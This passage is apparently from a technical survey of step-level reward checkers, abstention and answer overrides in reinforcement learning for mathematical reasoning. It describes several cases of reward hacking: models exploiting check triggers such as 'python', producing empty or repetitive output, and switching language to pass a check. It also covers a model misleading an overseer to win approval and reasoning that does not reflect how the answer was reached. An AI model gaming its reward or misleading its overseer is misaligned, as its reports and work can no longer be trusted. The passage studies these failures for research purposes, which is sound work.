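The test used 1,152 steps from PRM800K, of which 129 contained errors. Given one correct verdict and one mistaken verdict, the mistaken one had the higher entropy 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A method that only measured how similar the critiques were reached 66%. Entropy is informative, but using it to decide which flags to trust would still leave many mistakes. The judge was also weak. Its verdicts were right 77.4% of the time, while approving every step would have been right 88.9%.

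Ye and colleagues also separated uncertainty due to the model's lack of knowledge from uncertainty about the label itself. The first kind alone identified mistaken verdicts almost as well as the two kinds combined, which is encouraging because abstention is meant for gaps in the checker's knowledge. But generating ten critiques of every step with a 72B model would take a lot of compute during training.

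In *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) use dropout, which takes less computation and randomly switches off parts of the checker's network. They run the checker seven times on each step with 7% to 10% of the network switched off, and use the variance of the scores to measure its uncertainty. On their hardware, 18 of these runs took about as long as writing one new reasoning step.

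An experiment on 50 MATH-500 questions paired two checkers with two solution-writing models to see how checkers handle unfamiliar solutions. When the solutions were unlike the checker's training data, search accuracy fell and the variance of the scores rose. This fits the pattern abstention needs, where variance is higher when the checker is less reliable. However, search accuracy also depends on how good the solution-writing model is, so the checker may not account for the whole drop.

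Two of their examples show opposite mistakes. In one, the checker scored a false step 0.85 and a correct step 0.76, but the variance was 0.032 for the false step and only 0.001 for the correct one. In the other, a correct step with unusual phrasing got a low score and a high variance. This is the closest published case to B, though the step's phrasing was unusual rather than its method.

### Adding, subtracting or shrinking

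Once a checker reports its uncertainty, the simplest use is to subtract it from the score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a pessimistic and an optimistic version of the reward. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they are:

pessimistic reward = μ − σ² / (2β)

optimistic reward = μ + σ² / (2β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point during training. The pessimistic version covers several rules for combining the scores that an ensemble of reward models gives the same text. It approaches the average score as β becomes very large and the lowest score as β approaches zero.

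Pessimism, which means subtracting the reward model's uncertainty from its score, is a defense against reward hacking. A model in training tends to find text that the reward model overrates, and the subtraction lowers the reward for such text. In the example of the false step that scored 0.85, subtracting one standard deviation puts the false step at 0.67 and the correct one at 0.73, so the correct step ranks higher.

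In a false rejection, the score is too low instead of too high. For example, two steps might both have a BetaPRM mean of 0.2. One uses an unfamiliar method and has a concentration of 4, which gives a standard deviation of 0.18. The other makes a familiar kind of mistake and has a concentration of 100, which gives a standard deviation of 0.04. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers the unfamiliar step's score to 0.02 and the familiar mistake's score to 0.16. The unfamiliar step therefore gets the harsher penalty, although the checker has much less evidence against it.

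The table compares this rule with others. Where a rule requires them, the table uses an assumed average score of 0.75 for the steps in the group and an assumed standard deviation of 0.2 for their true quality.

| Rule | Unfamiliar step | Known bad step |
|---|---|---|
| Use the mean | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Subtract one standard deviation | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Add one standard deviation | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Multiply the score by a reliability weight | 0.11 | 0.19 |
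| Multiply the distance from the group mean by the weight | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Mask the step if its deviation is above 0.1 | no reward or penalty | 0.20 |

The reliability weight comes from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*:

weight = σ²_signal / (σ²_signal + σ²_noise)

The signal is the true variation among the items in the group, and the noise is the uncertainty about one item. The weight is 0.56 for the unfamiliar step and 0.96 for the known bad one. Multiplying an uncertain score by the weight moves it toward zero, which hurts the unfamiliar step. Multiplying the score's distance from the group mean by the weight instead moves the score toward that mean, which helps the step. Pan and colleagues use the second method, because they apply the weight to the advantage.

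The paper's own example shows a remaining problem. In a group of four chat responses, a reward model gives a concise, helpful response 8 and a verbose, hard-to-judge one 20. The group mean is 9, so the helpful response gets an advantage of −0.15 and the verbose one gets +1.66. The weight reduces the verbose response's advantage to nearly zero, but the formula still uses the unweighted group mean, so the helpful response remains below average. Without the verbose response, the mean would be about 5.3 and the helpful response would be well above it. A designer who uses such weights should therefore also apply them when calculating the group mean.

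Adding uncertainty does favor the unfamiliar step, but it gives the model a reason to write steps that confuse the checker. The tree search by Song, Ma and colleagues uses optimism more cautiously. It adds this bonus to a step's average score:

bonus = α√(2 log t / K)

where t is the step's position in the solution, K is the number of checker runs, and α is a setting. The variance doesn't appear in the formula. With their settings of α = 0.3 and K = 7, every candidate for the fifth step gets a bonus of 0.20. The variance determines which candidates count as uncertain, and an uncertain candidate gets extra checker runs if its score plus the bonus is close to the best reliable score. The search then divides its effort according to the average scores, without the bonus.

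The extra runs can correct an average that was low by chance, but if the checker reliably scores the step low, the average will stay low however many times it runs.

Shrinking a score toward the group mean also has a weakness. Under the table's assumptions, the false step at 0.85 would drop to 0.81 and still rank above the correct step at 0.76. Subtracting works better in that example, while shrinking works better for B. The choice depends on whether unreliable scores are more often too high or too low, and a designer considering an override worries that they are too low.

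### Why a score of zero is not neutral

Training compares scores within a group, so if the checker abstains by giving a step a score of zero, whether that score is neutral depends on the other scores.

Suppose the checker abstains on B's second step in the tournament group but still rejects C's. With the step-level method in *DeepSeekMath*, these are the standardized rewards before the method adds the rewards of later steps:

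| Treatment of B's second step | B's second step | C's second step | Approved steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the score of 0.1 | −2.08 | −2.08 | +0.48 |
| Replace it with 0 | −2.28 | −1.98 | +0.48 |
| Score all steps as −1, 0 or +1, and use 0 | −1.01 | −2.48 | +0.46 |
| Mask the step | 0 | −2.55 | +0.39 |
| Use the mean of the other steps | 0 | −2.63 | +0.41 |

On a scale from 0 to 1, replacing the score with zero penalizes B's step even more than the original flag did. On a scale from −1 to +1, a zero still gives B's step a negative reward, because most steps are correct and the group average is well above zero.

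Masking a step means leaving it out of the mean and standard deviation and giving it no reward of its own. Filling in the mean of the other steps has almost the same effect. Both make the penalty for C's step harsher, because removing a low score raises the average and narrows the spread. If a checker abstains often, designers can expect larger penalties for the steps it still flags.

Later rewards can still affect how a masked step is trained. With them included, B's second step gets +0.78, compared with −1.12 under the original score. To exclude the step completely, the designer would also have to remove its tokens from the update. That is usually a bad idea if there is an answer check, because the step would lose the credit it gets for the correct answer.

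Other reward rules need different ways of handling abstentions. VeriGate adds up the raw scores before standardizing, so leaving a score out is the same as giving it zero. Filling in the group mean avoids this. CAPO subtracts a penalty from the answer reward, so giving a step no penalty is the same as approving it. If the checker abstains on B's second step, that step gets the same +0.63 as every other step in B. This is lenient, but the whole +0.63 comes from the reward for the correct answer.

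### When the checker is confidently wrong

The main objection to abstention is that a checker may be confident about a method it has never seen. It may have learned that short arguments without calculations are usually wrong, and reject B's argument for that reason. All ten critiques could repeat the same mistake, and all seven dropout runs could return a score near 0.1. The designer would then see a low score with low uncertainty, just as when the checker rejects a step with a familiar error.

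The theoretical results don't rule this out. In the proof for their uncertainty-aware search, Song, Ma and colleagues assume that the checker's scores are right on average for every step. A checker that always underrates a valid method violates that assumption.

An ensemble of checkers can catch such mistakes only if its members are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. BayesianPRM gives its heads different fixed random components to keep them from becoming identical, but the heads share a language model and learn from the same labels. If those labels come from a model that could rarely continue from B's step, every head will learn to score such steps low. Hahami and colleagues note earlier evidence that ensembles can share failure modes, and point out that a variance estimate from five members has a relative error of about 71%. Training the members on different kinds of labels, such as human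 labels and sampled continuations, would test disagreement better than giving them different random starting points.

The other common reply is to calibrate the checker so that its scores match observed success rates, and 10% of the steps it scores at 0.1 turn out to be valid. But calibration only constrains the average over steps with the same score. Suppose 1,000 steps score 0.1 and 100 of them are valid. If 20 of the 1,000 use the elimination argument and all 20 are valid, the checker is still perfectly calibrated, even though it scored every use of that argument far too low.

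Pan and colleagues go further and use held-out data to calibrate an interval around each score. These intervals cover the true reward at a chosen rate, such as 90%, on new examples from the same distribution. Reinforcement learning changes the distribution by changing what the model writes, and they acknowledge that a severe shift could make the intervals unreliable. Recalibrating on steps from the current model would help, but someone would first have to judge those steps by a more reliable method.

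Abstention can still be worthwhile if it removes a larger share of the false flags than of the right ones. In the earlier example, with 80 right flags and 90 false ones, 47% of the flags were right. If the checker abstains on 40% of each kind, the figure stays at 47%. To raise it, the checker must be less certain about false flags than about right ones.

The entropy result gives a rough idea of the possible gain. Assume that the 68% figure, which covers all verdicts, also applies to flags, that each solution has one flag, and that the uncertainties of right and false flags follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that discards 30% of the right flags would then discard about 55% of the false ones:

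| | Right flags | False flags | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flags | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Flags the checker keeps | 56 | 40 | 58% |
| Flags on which it abstains | 24 | 50 | 32% |

This helps, but 40 sound solutions would still be penalized, likely including any that use new methods the checker confidently rejects. A team can produce this table for its own checker by having people review a sample of flags with high and low uncertainty. The sample should deliberately include unusual solutions, since a random one may contain hardly any.

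### Evidence from selection and evidence from training

Most experiments used uncertainty to choose or find solutions from a fixed model. The table lists what each one did. The last method, Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting, comes from *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026).

| Method | Use of uncertainty in the experiments | Did the model that solves the task train on the result? |
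|---|---|---|
| BetaPRM | Picking solutions and deciding when to sample more | No |
| BayesianPRM | Picking solutions and setting the number of samples | No |
| Entropy over critiques | Setting aside unreliable verdicts | No |
| Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search | Choosing which partial solutions to recheck | No, only a controller for the search did |
| Pan and colleagues' reliability weights | Finding the most reliable reward predictions | No |
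| Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting | Reducing uncertain rewards | Yes, in grid worlds and simulated robots |

The tree search offers the clearest evidence that uncertainty helps a fixed model. Song, Ma and colleagues compared their basic search, which uses uncertainty, with a version that ran the checker once and ignored uncertainty. On MATH-500, the basic search scored 87.7% against 85.6% with a Qwen model and a Qwen checker, and 64.5% against 57.7% with a Llama model and the Math-Shepherd checker. The gain was larger for the less closely matched pair, as expected if uncertainty helps with unfamiliar solutions. Some of the gain may come simply from averaging several checker runs.

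These results don't carry over directly to training, because a negative advantage makes the model less likely to use B's method in the future, while selection only passes it over once. Subtracting uncertainty can therefore improve selection and still be a poor training reward for flagged steps.

Pan and colleagues say their method reduces reward hacking, but their reported experiments test only the reward model's predictions. On the HelpSteer dataset of rated responses, for example, the model explained 54% of the variation in ratings for the half of responses where its predictions were most certain, while a standard model explained 36% on a random half. They leave broader tests in reinforcement learning to future work.

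Singha trained agents with a method that lowers a reward when an ensemble of value estimates disagrees or when simulated human ratings vary. It cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%, and safety violations stayed near zero when Singha added 10% to 30% noise to the ratings. This shows that lowering uncertain rewards can work during training, but the agents were not language models, and the method targets rewards that are too high. It also assumes that the error in the reward grows with uncertainty, which is not true of a checker that is confident but wrong.

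A proper test of abstention would train the same language model in separate runs with all flags active, with an override, and with uncertain flags masked. A fourth run would mask the same number of flags at random. Without that control, any improvement could come from having fewer penalties rather than from removing the right ones.

### Combining abstention with an override

An override uses the final answer to decide how much to trust a flag, while abstention uses the checker's uncertainty, so combining them lets a designer distinguish between flags that an override alone would treat alike. In the example with 170 flags, only 47% are right. If wrong penalties and missed flaws do equal harm, penalties are justified only when at least half the flags are right, so a designer with no measure of uncertainty should cancel them all. With abstention, the designer can keep the penalties for the confident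 flags, 58% of which are right, and mask the rest.

The checker's uncertainty also lets the reward rule distinguish B from C. In CAPO, if the checker abstains on B's second step but still flags C's, B's step gets +0.63 and C's gets −0.38. If the checker is instead unsure about C's step and confident about B's, the two rewards swap, so the rule depends on the checker recognizing which step it cannot judge.

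When the checker abstains and an answer check is available, ordinary GRPO still gives some information about steps. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves that training on final answers alone is equivalent to using step rewards estimated from the average outcome of the sampled solutions. When several solutions in a group share a beginning, its credit depends on how often they succeed. This doesn't help much with a step that appears in only one solution, because its credit depends entirely on that solution's answer.

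Abstention is most useful when the final answer is wrong, because an override can't apply. In the 50-player example, the model subtracts incorrectly and answers 48, so no correct answer cancels the flag on the elimination argument. A checker that abstains on that argument could penalize the subtraction alone. Abstention also helps when every solution in a group fails, which is when VeriGate relies on the step checker.

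Proofs and open questions may have no answer check. Abstention can still work for them because it depends only on the checker's output, and masking needs no reference answer. However, without a correct answer as evidence that the reasoning was sound, a larger share of the checker's flags are likely to be right, so abstaining at the same rate lets more real errors through.

If the checker abstains on most steps of such a problem, little remains to train on. The team can send those steps to a person or a stronger model and use the verdicts both as rewards and as new labels for the checker.

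## What training reinforces when flawed solutions are rescued

An override rewards C's muddled argument along with B's proof. The harm extends beyond C's solution because training makes similar solutions more likely. How far a flawed method spreads depends largely on how often it reaches the right answer.

### How a lucky method gains ground

Suppose a model has two ways of tackling hard questions. In half of its attempts it guesses an answer and writes plausible reasoning around it. In the other half it works the problem through and succeeds 10% of the time. A guess is right 25% of the time on questions with four options, and perhaps 1% of the time when the answer is a number. Out of 1,000 attempts:

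| | Multiple choice | Numeric answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses, out of 500 | 125 | 5 |
| Correct genuine attempts, out of 500 | 50 | 50 |
| Guesses as a share of all correct solutions | 71% | 9% |

Under a full override, every correct solution earns the same reward. Guesses are half of the attempts but 71% of the rewarded solutions on multiple-choice questions, so training makes guessing more common. On numeric questions they are only 9% of the rewarded solutions, and training makes guessing rarer. (Genuine attempts can do worse than chance on multiple-choice questions, because the wrong options often match common mistakes.)

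Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give this a formal basis. They treat a model's solutions as choices among recurring methods, some good and some bad, and show that under GRPO the gap in average advantage between good and bad methods is

J / σ

where J is the rate at which the check accepts good solutions minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Bad methods die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If "good" means a genuine attempt, J is 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15 for the multiple-choice questions and 0.10 − 0.01 = +0.09 for the numeric ones. Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by corrupting the rewards of a 3B model that was learning to write Python. Its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

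Genuine attempts earn more reward than guessing once they succeed more than 25% of the time. But the model may never reach that rate, because it practices genuine reasoning less and less while guessing earns more.

C's mistake is harder to get rid of than a guess. For any even number of players, C's method takes half that number as the count of first-round games and adds one less than that half, which always gives the right total. The answer check therefore accepts C's method as often as B's proof, and no amount of training on answers alone will favor the proof. In the model that Rad and colleagues analyze, when methods succeed equally often, the one that starts out most common eventually replaces the others, because the model samples it, and so reinforces it, more often. If C's method is more common than B's proof at the start, a full override could eliminate the proof without ever penalizing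 it. Real language models are more complicated, since practice with one method can improve another.

### Flawed successes early and late in training

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked correct answers reached through flawed reasoning during training and tested a penalty for them. In one example, a competition problem, Alice chooses a set of positive integers and Bob lists every finite set whose largest element is in Alice's. Bob's list has 2,024 sets, and the task is to find the sum of Alice's numbers. Her set is {4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11}, which adds up to 55. The model miscounted Bob's sets and chose the numbers from 1 to 10, which didn't meet even its own incorrect condition. Its answer was still correct because those numbers also add up to 55.

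Before training, 20% to 40% of three models' correct answers came from flawed reasoning, as judged by a 32B model. Flaws were most common on problems the model rarely solved and much less common on problems it usually solved, so one would expect the flawed share to fall as training raises accuracy. But when Ding and colleagues trained a 7B model with a reward based only on its answers, its accuracy rose and the flawed share stayed near 30%. This is consistent with the reward reinforcing flawed methods, but doesn't prove it.

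They then gave flawed successes the same reward as wrong answers. The model improved more slowly at first than one trained on answers alone, but ended up well ahead on AIME 2024. They conclude that flawed successes help early in training, when the model can't yet produce many sound solutions, but hold it back later.

FAPO's penalty tries to keep the early benefit. A sound solution with the right answer earns +1, a flawed success earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. These values never change, but GRPO compares each reward with the group mean, so a flawed success gets a positive advantage when wrong answers outnumber sound solutions and a negative one when sound solutions are in the majority. The table shows the advantage of a flawed success in groups of eight, assuming the detector makes no mistakes:

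| Sound / flawed / wrong | Full override (+1) | FAPO (0) | Treated as wrong (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 / 7 | +2.65 | +2.65 | 0 |
| 1 / 1 / 6 | +1.73 | +0.90 | −0.38 |
| 3 / 2 / 3 | +0.77 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 5 / 2 / 1 | +0.38 | −0.71 | −1.29 |
| 6 / 2 / 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

The best argument for rescuing flawed solutions is the case in the first row, where the only solution with a correct answer has flawed reasoning. Treating that solution as wrong makes all eight rewards equal, so the model learns nothing from the group. FAPO reinforces the solution exactly as strongly as a full override would, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction in its reward.

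The same row also shows that FAPO does nothing to discourage guessing when a model can only guess. On a four-option question, a guess earns 0 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, for an average of −0.75. A genuine attempt that succeeds with probability s, and has no flaws when it succeeds, earns 2s − 1 on average, which is higher than −0.75 once s exceeds 12.5%. Under a full override the threshold is 25%, so FAPO halves it, but a model with a success rate below 12.5% will still learn to guess.

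### How well the penalty worked

The penalty needs a detector that is accurate and fast enough to run on every correct solution. Ding and colleagues found that many existing models flagged trivial faults, such as unsimplified fractions. To train a better one, they collected correct solutions from models of various sizes and had a 32B model look for the first error in each, keeping a solution only if three runs gave the same result. They then trained a 4B model by reinforcement learning to find the errors. The reward was +1 for a right verdict on the whole solution and −1 for a wrong one. When the model correctly judged a solution flawed, they subtracted up to 1 point depending on how far its chosen step was from the true error. This makes guessing "flawed" less rewarding, because a correct guess no longer gets full reward if the model picks the wrong step.

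On ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, the trained detector caught 91.4% of the flawed solutions, and 87.5% of its flags were right. Before training, the same model caught 97.9%, but only 69.4% of its flags were right.

A 32B model trained with the penalty did better on all six benchmarks than one trained on answers alone:

| Benchmark | Answers only | FAPO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% |
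| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% |
| AMC | 85.0% | 91.6% |
| MATH | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 28.6% | 33.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, multiple choice) | 51.0% | 53.1% |

The share of correct solutions with flawed reasoning fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on AIME 2024 and from 10.9% to 1.7% on AIME 2025. The 32B model that judged these solutions had also labeled the detector's training data, so part of the drop could reflect solutions that suit this judge. People also checked 20 correct solutions from each model on each of three benchmarks and found fewer flaws after FAPO on all three, but the samples are too small to tell by how much.

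On GPQA-Diamond, the flawed share fell only slightly, from 45.7% to 42.0%. The high starting figure is unsurprising because multiple-choice questions are easy to guess. The improvement may be small because the training problems were all mathematical. Ding and colleagues leave training on multiple-choice questions, which would be a harder test of their penalty, to future work.

The trained model also wrote shorter solutions, which the FAPO paper attributes to fewer solutions that go wrong and then recover. The paper regards long self-correction as a kind of flawed success that a capable model should outgrow. That is reasonable on problems the model can solve directly. On harder problems, trying an idea and abandoning it may be the only way to reach the answer, and FAPO stops protecting such attempts on a given problem once sound solutions outnumber wrong ones.

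In another experiment, the reward was based on the proportion of correct steps before the first error. The model learned to write only its highest-confidence steps. Accuracy improved early and then stalled, and the reasoning had more unexplained jumps. So replacing the answer reward with finer step rewards can produce the kind of reasoning the designer wanted to penalize.

### A small comparison of answer, step and mixed rewards

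*Reward Granularity in RLVR*, whose three mixtures of step and answer rewards came up earlier, also measured whether the reasoning was valid. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on grade-school problems and had GPT-4o judge its reasoning on 45 of the test questions:

| Training reward | Accuracy on 1,319 questions | Valid reasoning on 45 questions |
|---|---|---|
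| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Answers only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% steps, 90% answers | 49.3% | not reported |
| 50% steps, 50% answers | 57.4% | not reported |
| 90% steps, 10% answers | 61.1% | 60% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |

Answer-only training has no step penalties, so it is the closest case here to a full override. It raised accuracy while valid reasoning became less common, which fits the account of flawed methods spreading. But in the reported figures, valid reasoning was even less common with step rewards alone, which contradicts the abstract's claim that they gave more valid steps than answer-only training. The model trained on step rewards wrote long solutions that often contradicted themselves. When a 10% weight on the answer was added, validity rose from 22% to 60%, so the answer reward may have helped keep the reasoning coherent.

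These results are too weak to settle which reward rule to use. Each condition had a single training run, and the gap between 40% and 60% is nine questions. The step reward also measured whether steps agreed with a reference solution, not whether they were valid. If the reference for the tournament problem went round by round, as A does, B's proof would earn little for its key step. None of the mixtures was an override, because the weight on the step reward was the same whether or not the answer was right.

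### An override that weakens as the model improves

FAPO suggests being lenient with flawed successes while a problem is hard and penalizing them once the model can solve it soundly. Xie and colleagues reached a similar view while developing CAPO, in which the answer reward outweighs the step penalty. They found the step signal most useful late in training. They also observed that correct steps early on may not lead to a correct answer, and that rewarding them can even slow learning.

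A designer could weaken the override on a fixed schedule, but one model can be at an early stage on some problems and a late stage on others. FAPO avoids the need for a schedule because each group sets its own switching point. In general, if a flawed success earns 1 − λ, it starts to get a negative advantage when

sound solutions / wrong solutions > 2/λ − 1

Ding and colleagues tried three switching points with a 7B model:

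| Penalty takes effect when sound solutions are | Reward for a flawed success | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 32.1 |
| More than twice as common as wrong ones | 1/3 | 34.6 |
| More common than wrong ones | 0 | 36.8 |
| More than half as common as wrong ones | −1/3 | 39.6 |

(The rewards here are calculated from the formula because the λ values printed with these results don't fit it.) The harshest penalty did best, so if flawed successes help a model reach sound ones, this model seems to have needed them only briefly. But a larger λ makes the penalty both earlier and larger, so the comparison can't show which change helped. It also omits the simplest alternative, treating flawed successes as wrong throughout.

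The main argument against weakening the override is that, as explained earlier, flags on correct solutions become less reliable as reasoning improves. Suppose a detector catches 91% of flawed solutions and wrongly flags 6% of sound ones. These rates are roughly what FAPO's detector would need to match its benchmark precision if 30% of the solutions were flawed. They give these results as the flawed share falls:

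| Flawed share of correct solutions | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|
| 30% | 87% |
| 7% | 53% |
| 2% | 24% |

FAPO reduced the share of flawed solutions to about 7% on one competition and 2% on another. If the same rates applied there, half to three quarters of the penalties would fall on sound solutions, at the point when the group mean makes those penalties largest.

Some of those solutions may use new methods, and a lost method is hard to recover. Suppose B's elimination argument appears in 2% of a model's solutions. A group of 16 solutions then has a 28% chance of including it. If false flags cut its frequency to 0.2%, that chance falls to 3%, and the model can rarely relearn the method even after someone fixes the checker. Rad and colleagues point out that this kind of training can't bring back a method whose probability has reached zero.

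The override only partly protects such a method, because training tends to favor the most common of several equally successful methods anyway. But this drift is slow compared with the effect of a steady negative advantage.

A better rule than weakening the override over time is therefore to weaken it while many solutions with correct answers are flawed, and to strengthen it again when few are. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to when that happens, because in the answer-only run that Ding and colleagues tracked, accuracy rose while the share of correct answers with flawed solutions hardly changed.

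### When the answer check is wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that answers marked correct are correct. If the answer key for the tournament problem wrongly listed 62, the answer check would reject A, B and C and accept D. With answer rewards alone, D would get an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. The step checker correctly flagged D's last step, but a full override would cancel that flag. An override makes a wrongly accepted answer more harmful because it removes the other signal that might have caught the error.

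Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic checks in *Checking the Checkers*. They conclude that the rate of errors matters less than whether the model can learn to produce them. Random errors mostly slow learning, but a wrong acceptance that the model can trigger at will can stop progress or destroy what the model has learned, even if it is rare at first. They also count a right answer reached through invalid steps as a wrong acceptance if the designer wants valid reasoning. By that standard, C's method is dangerous because it works every time.

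Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, showed the difference with long decimal sums, where they could control the check's mistakes exactly. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies for one of the models:

| The check also accepts | Final accuracy | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 85.6% | To do the sums |
| Any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | To open with the word and mostly reason correctly |
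| Any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | To write code-like text and make up its output |

The model still did the arithmetic with "Certainly", but training did not reward it for improving. With "python", the rewarded habit replaced the arithmetic. A trigger that worked only half the time gave too small an advantage to become dominant. This matches the guessing calculation, in which training favors proper work over an unreliable trick once the proper work succeeds more often.

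Some checks that accept wrong answers do less damage. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which weak unit tests accepted some incorrect programs. The training reward was too high, but accuracy on separate tests hardly changed, and the wrong acceptances did not increase over 800 training steps.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found a much faster failure when they trained models on a step checker alone. This eventually led to reward hacking, in which the model wrote irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. Combining the step checker with an answer check prevented this and generally worked well. With a 7B mathematics model, adding an answer check on a tenth of the problems to the step checker raised average accuracy from 49.3% to 53.3%.

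In another run, with the step rewards doubled, training collapsed. At step 361, long and highly repetitive solutions began to pass the answer check. By step 365, about five model updates later, rewards and accuracy were falling sharply. Cheng and colleagues say many of these solutions were being accepted by then, and blame them for teaching the model to repeat itself. They tried counting repetitive solutions as wrong, but this helped little because the model learned forms of repetition that their detector missed. Solutions that failed the answer check became longer and more repetitive at the same time, so the accepted ones may have been a symptom of the collapse as well as a cause.

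The step checker also didn't flag the repetition, which was absent from its training data, so an override didn't cause this failure. But the failure shows how little time a team may have to react. A team that reviews a sample of rescued solutions every few hundred updates could miss the whole collapse.

Checks that compare answers by fixed rules more often reject correct answers written in an unexpected form than accept wrong ones. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tested three such checks on 750 solutions to problems whose answers are hard to compare automatically. The checks accepted 10.1%, 38.6% and 68.4% of the correct answers, and at most 1.6% of the wrong ones. For ordinary mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report that such checks accept an average of 86% to 93% of correct answers.

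For an override, rejecting correct answers is a safer mistake than accepting wrong ones, but it still does harm. The strictest of the three checks would reject nine out of ten correct solutions, and any steps wrongly flagged in them would keep their full penalty. Solutions that use an unusual method may be rejected more often than most if the method leads to an unusual form of the answer, such as an unsimplified sum. The model can also learn to satisfy the check in unintended ways. When Egashira and colleagues made a check reject correct answers in English, the model started answering in Chinese.

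HERO, the method that Tao and colleagues propose, adds a reward model that scores whole solutions. The answer check places each solution in one of two reward bands, and the reward model's score determines its position within the band. If each band extends 0.05 either way, accepted solutions earn between 0.95 and 1.05, and rejected ones earn between −0.05 and 0.05. A correct solution that the check rejects can therefore still rank above other rejected solutions, which matters most when the check rejects the whole group.

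Tao and colleagues trained a 4B model on easily checked problems and tested it on two sets of hard-to-check problems. Accuracy averaged 66.3% with HERO, 57.1% with the answer check alone and 54.6% with the reward model alone. On one of those sets, accuracy rose from 62.2% to 65.2% when the reward model graded only accepted solutions during training, to 68.4% when it graded only rejected ones, and to 73.2% when it graded both. The reward model's grading helped more among rejected solutions, which are not affected by an override that applies only to accepted ones.

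## Whether the override makes reasoning harder to inspect

OpenAI's second reason for grading steps was safety, because a model rewarded for approved steps should reason in ways that people can follow and check. An override rewards some steps that the checker rejected, so it could weaken this benefit even while it improves accuracy.

### The argument against overrides

The argument draws on a 2022 essay by Ought, the organization behind the AI research assistant Elicit. Ought placed AI systems on a range from process-based to outcome-based. In a process-based system, people understand how the task divides into parts and supervise the reasoning steps directly. In an outcome-based system, training adjusts the whole system at once to improve the final result. Ought favored process-based systems because they can work on tasks where nobody can observe the outcome, such as long-range forecasting,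 and because they give a model no outcome measure to game.

Applied to an override, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Step supervision keeps a model to steps that its overseer understands and approves.
2. An override rewards steps that the overseer rejected, as long as the answer is right.
3. In those solutions, training therefore favors whatever gets results, whether or not anyone understands it.

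Ought also explains why such exceptions might spread. A designer starts with components that each have a clear function, then tunes them all to improve one overall metric. The components gradually drift from their original functions until nobody can interpret them separately. For example, MuZero, a system that learned to play Go and chess, has a component that looks like a model of the game. Training optimized it jointly with the other components, so it need not represent the game in a way that people could recognize. A step checker retrained on final answers can also drift, from judging whether a step is valid to predicting whether the solution will succeed.

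Ought still expected things to go fairly well if powerful systems were largely process-based, with small amounts of outcome-based optimization. One of its examples also suggests a more cautious way to use outcomes, in which people pick out the actions that look good in advance and predicted results decide only between those that look about equally good. In the tournament group, the answer check would then choose only among solutions whose steps the checker had approved, so it would favor A and leave B rejected.

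The checker can reject steps that a person would accept, so the second premise is wrong to equate the checker with the overseer. Most people would follow B's elimination argument within a minute, so overriding its rejection brings training closer to what a human overseer wants. The premise holds only for steps that a person would also reject or couldn't judge either.

The first premise is also too strong, because step supervision covers only what the model writes, not the unobserved computation that produces it. Approving a step shows that the text is acceptable, but not that it describes what the model was doing. Training on approval also rewards steps that look better than they are, if the checker can't tell the difference.

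### Three kinds of opacity

Reasoning can be hard to inspect in three ways, and an override affects each of them differently.

- **Nobody can follow the steps.** A solution might rely on notation of the model's own or on a leap that no reader can fill in.
- **The steps don't drive the answer.** A model might remember that the answer is 63 and write out A's six rounds anyway. Every step is clear and true, but reading them tells nobody where the answer came from.
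- **Nobody can trace the reasons for a reward.** Someone who sees that B's second step earned a positive advantage may be unable to tell whether the checker approved it, abstained or lost out to the answer check.

The argument above is mainly about steps that nobody can follow.

### Approval before the consequences are known

Google DeepMind researchers built a training method around a strict version of step supervision. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the way ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that come after it:

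ordinary value of step i = r_i + γ × r_(i+1) + γ² × r_(i+2) + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the later rewards with an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be:

MONA value of step i = r_i + approval_i

Training never credits a step for rewards that come later. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only through steps whose usefulness the overseer can see in advance.

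MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns an undeserved reward through two or more steps that are each necessary but insufficient alone. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to win approval for its current step, even by misleading the overseer, so MONA does not protect against single-step hacks.

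MONA works only if the approval of a step doesn't depend on the step's observed consequences. This excludes labels from sampled continuations, such as Math-Shepherd's, and overrides, which change a step's reward based on what it led to. If a designer applied MONA to each reasoning step in the tournament group, B's correct answer would earn credit only for the step that states it, and the elimination argument would keep its score of 0.1.

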